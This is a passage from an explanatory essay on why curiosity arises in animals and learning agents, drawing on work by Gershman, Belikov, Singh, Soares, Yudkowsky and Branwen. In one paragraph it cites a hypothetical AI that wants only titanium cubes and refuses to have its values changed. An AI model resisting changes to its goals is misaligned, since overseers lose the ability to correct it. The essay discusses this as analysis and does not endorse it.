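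Learning from reproductive success alone would be impractical. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that about 2% of random human sexual encounters lead to a successful birth. Someone who found only births rewarding would have very little to learn from. They credit the economist Arthur Robson with the point that rewards for intermediate goals, such as eating certain nutrients, give a learner many more examples.

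These arguments compare tastes with inborn knowledge. The case for the evolutionary explanation is weaker when tastes are compared with inborn behaviour, which it also has to address. Branwen points out that a kitten has to learn to hunt because nothing can copy an adult cat's trained brain into it. But when the same simple action has been right for many generations, an animal can inherit the action itself. Many animals freeze when they sense danger, for example, and moths fly towards light.

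Exploring is less uniform, because the best place to look differs from one life to the next. A simple rule such as "walk towards anything that smells unfamiliar" could still cover many cases, and it is hardly more complicated than a reward for unfamiliar smells. But the reward is more flexible, since it can also teach an animal to open a door or press a bar to reach something new. The learned reward of Zheng and colleagues had a similar advantage when the agent's controls changed.

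Their experiment also built in this premise by letting only the reward network carry knowledge from one lifetime to the next. In RL², the policy itself carries over, and no curiosity reward is needed. Whether curiosity appears as a reward therefore depends partly on what the next generation can inherit.

### Other things selection could have built in

Belikov reasons that since nature doesn't define a reward function for organisms, evolution must have given them some intrinsic preferences. This is right if animals learn from rewards at all, but it doesn't follow that one of those rewards is for exploring. Selection could instead have improved how animals plan, as with the planner that tracks the worm, or made them optimistic about actions they hadn't tried.

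Gershman proposes something else that selection could have built in, although he doesn't present it as an evolutionary theory. In his account, agents choose their own goals, and they prefer goals that they expect to turn out better than their current estimates. The score of a goal $g$ is

$$U_g = V_g - \hat V_g,$$

where $V_g$ is the true value of pursuing the goal and $\hat V_g$ is the agent's estimate. A goal worth 0.8 that the agent values at 0.3 scores 0.5. After the agent has learned what the goal is worth, the score falls to 0 and the agent moves on. An impossible goal that the agent correctly values at 0 also scores 0, so the agent ignores it.

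Such a rule would lead to much curious behaviour without a separate reward for novelty. It also uses a signal that many learning systems already calculate, the difference between the reward they expected and the reward they got. Inheriting the rule might therefore require less new machinery than a novelty detector would.

The rule is difficult to apply because an agent has to predict its own mistakes. If it knew that its estimate of 0.3 was too low, it could raise the estimate. The rule therefore works only if estimates change slowly and the agent has some other way to tell which goals will surprise it. Gershman says he has not fully worked out the framework as a practical algorithm.

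A built-in reward for exploring would also have to avoid the failures of the artificial ones. Belikov reviews several of these artificial rewards, including one for how much control an agent's actions give it over what happens next. An agent with this reward may stay in a small area from which it can reach many different states.

Belikov suggests that a limited energy supply could keep a curious agent from getting stuck in front of something like a television, because an agent that stayed in one place would eventually run out of energy. He proposes an experiment to test the idea. If he is right, selection did not have to produce a perfect curiosity reward, because hunger would make an animal move on.

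### Whether intrinsic and extrinsic motivation differ in kind

Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation differ only in how directly the rewarded activity contributes to evolutionary success. Sex contributes more directly than childhood play does, but both are only predictors of that success. They add that, strictly speaking, every inborn reward is intrinsic, since none is evolutionary success itself.

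In an artificial agent, the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic reward remains clear, because the outer loop counts only the extrinsic reward. Animals have no reward signal that equals their fitness, so nothing in them corresponds exactly to the task reward. The pleasures of eating and play are both proxies for fitness.

How directly an activity contributes to fitness also depends on the circumstances. In the boxes experiment, opening a box was almost extrinsic when it led straight to a meal, and clearly intrinsic while the boxes were still empty. Singh and colleagues don't propose a way to measure directness, so it is hard to say where something like the taste of ripe fruit falls between extrinsic and intrinsic.

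Their argument still leaves a difference between curiosity and other motives, because rewards can also differ in what they depend on. A reward for food depends on what the animal eats and how hungry it is, while a reward for novelty depends on what it has already experienced.

Past experience also affects appetite, since people tire of a food they eat repeatedly. But an animal that has eaten will get hungry again, whereas a place it has thoroughly explored stays familiar unless the animal forgets it or the place changes. This difference would remain even if a reward for novelty contributed to fitness as directly as a reward for food.

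### Curious behaviour without a curiosity drive

Nate Soares, who works on the risks of advanced AI, argues in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* (2023) that people confuse three things: curiosity as something they enjoy and care about for its own sake, the drive that evolution used to produce certain useful behaviour, and the behaviour itself, such as noticing a surprise and investigating until one can explain it.

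A capable AI will probably need curious behaviour, but Soares argues that it need not have a drive behind that behaviour or care about discovery. He makes the same point about survival. A machine that has to fetch coffee can work out, without any fear of death, that it should avoid being hit by a truck because otherwise it could not deliver the coffee. Soares is replying to people who expect an AI to be curious "just like us" and sometimes hope that it would keep humans around because they are interesting.

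Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky develop the argument in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say an AI could estimate the value of information instead of feeling curious. The obvious objection is that some discoveries can't be foreseen. Someone who digs up an odd patch of ground on a whim may find buried treasure, even though no calculation would have justified digging there.

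They reply that such whims already reflect what used to be worth investigating. An AI could study past cases in which information turned out to be unexpectedly useful and adopt a policy based on them, such as always investigating a strange squawking in the bathroom but digging up discoloured soil only when digging is easy. It would have no more reason to start enjoying these investigations than a driver has to take a pill that makes opening car doors enjoyable.

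The experiments support the central point, since the recurrent network gave up expected reward to learn which arm was best even though it had no reward for curiosity. However, the problem was very small, and exact calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger ones.

An agent that cannot do the full calculation needs shortcuts, such as the rule "always investigate strange squawking". Much like a curiosity reward, this rule assigns a value to a kind of experience in advance. It differs from a drive because the agent would drop it on finding that it no longer helped. By that test, even the learned reward in Empty Rooms behaves more like a rule than a drive, because it stops favouring new places when the agent finds the goal.

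Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that an AI that started out with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. This is plausible if the AI doesn't care about the drive itself. But they argue on the same page that an AI that only wanted titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wanted happiness, because fewer cubes would result. An AI that valued discovery for its own sake would have the same kind of reason to keep valuing it. They briefly acknowledge this exception, and they allow that an AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop exploratory desires of its own.

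### Agents that copy weights and pool experience

Branwen posted nearly the same text as a comment on Soares's essay. Branwen agrees that machines may not need curiosity, but for a different reason, which is that curiosity solves a problem animals have because most of their knowledge dies with them. A robot cat could start with a copy of the trained network of every robot cat before it. It would only need to adjust to the details of its own body, which might take seconds or minutes, so it would not need a playful kittenhood.

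Agents can also share what they learn while they are still active. In the earlier example, trying the unknown option reduces reward by 0.9 on average and then adds 0.09 per later episode, so a single agent with a lifetime of two episodes should not try it. Now suppose that 1,000 agents face the same option with the same hidden payoff. If one of them tries it in the first episode and tells the others, the group's total expected gain in the second episode is $1{,}000 \times 0.09 = 90$. Sharing therefore makes the information much more valuable, but only one of the 1,000 agents has to explore to obtain it.

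That agent need not be curious either. Branwen suggests giving each agent a different hypothesis about the world and having it act as though that hypothesis were certainly true until it succeeds or fails. The shared model would then learn from all the results. The population would explore thoroughly even though each member pursued only its own hypothesis.

Branwen also expects that simple random actions, simulations and the huge supply of recorded human behaviour will often provide enough experience. Random actions are the weakest of these suggestions because they rarely succeed at tasks that need a long sequence of correct steps. Running more copies helps only if some of them occasionally succeed. A recording of someone completing the sequence would be more useful, but there may be no recording for a problem that nobody has solved.

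### Why curiosity drives may appear anyway

Another commenter on Soares's essay expected powerful AI systems to have curiosity drives unless developers made a considerable effort to avoid it. The commenter granted that a superintelligence might reason its way to exploring whenever that was useful, but asked "how do you get there?" A system that is still learning cannot yet reason this way. A curiosity drive gives it additional reward to learn from, so it can improve its skills and its model of the world through free play.

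Some of the experiments with memory agents support this. RL² agents sometimes learned not to explore at all. A novelty bonus during training made the best agents on the invisible path far more successful, even though these agents had copied weights and a lot of training experience.

There is weaker evidence that such drives will appear by default. Researchers added the novelty bonus by hand, and other methods, such as Norman and Clune's pair of policies, sometimes made it unnecessary.

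A bonus that speeds up training also does not necessarily leave the agent with a lasting desire for novelty. If the bonus fades out during training, as in HyperX, the agent might explore only where exploring increases task reward, or it might keep investigating new things out of habit after this stopped being useful. To tell these apart, researchers could remove the bonus, continue training on task reward, and then offer the agent a novel but useless object that it can investigate only by giving up a little reward.
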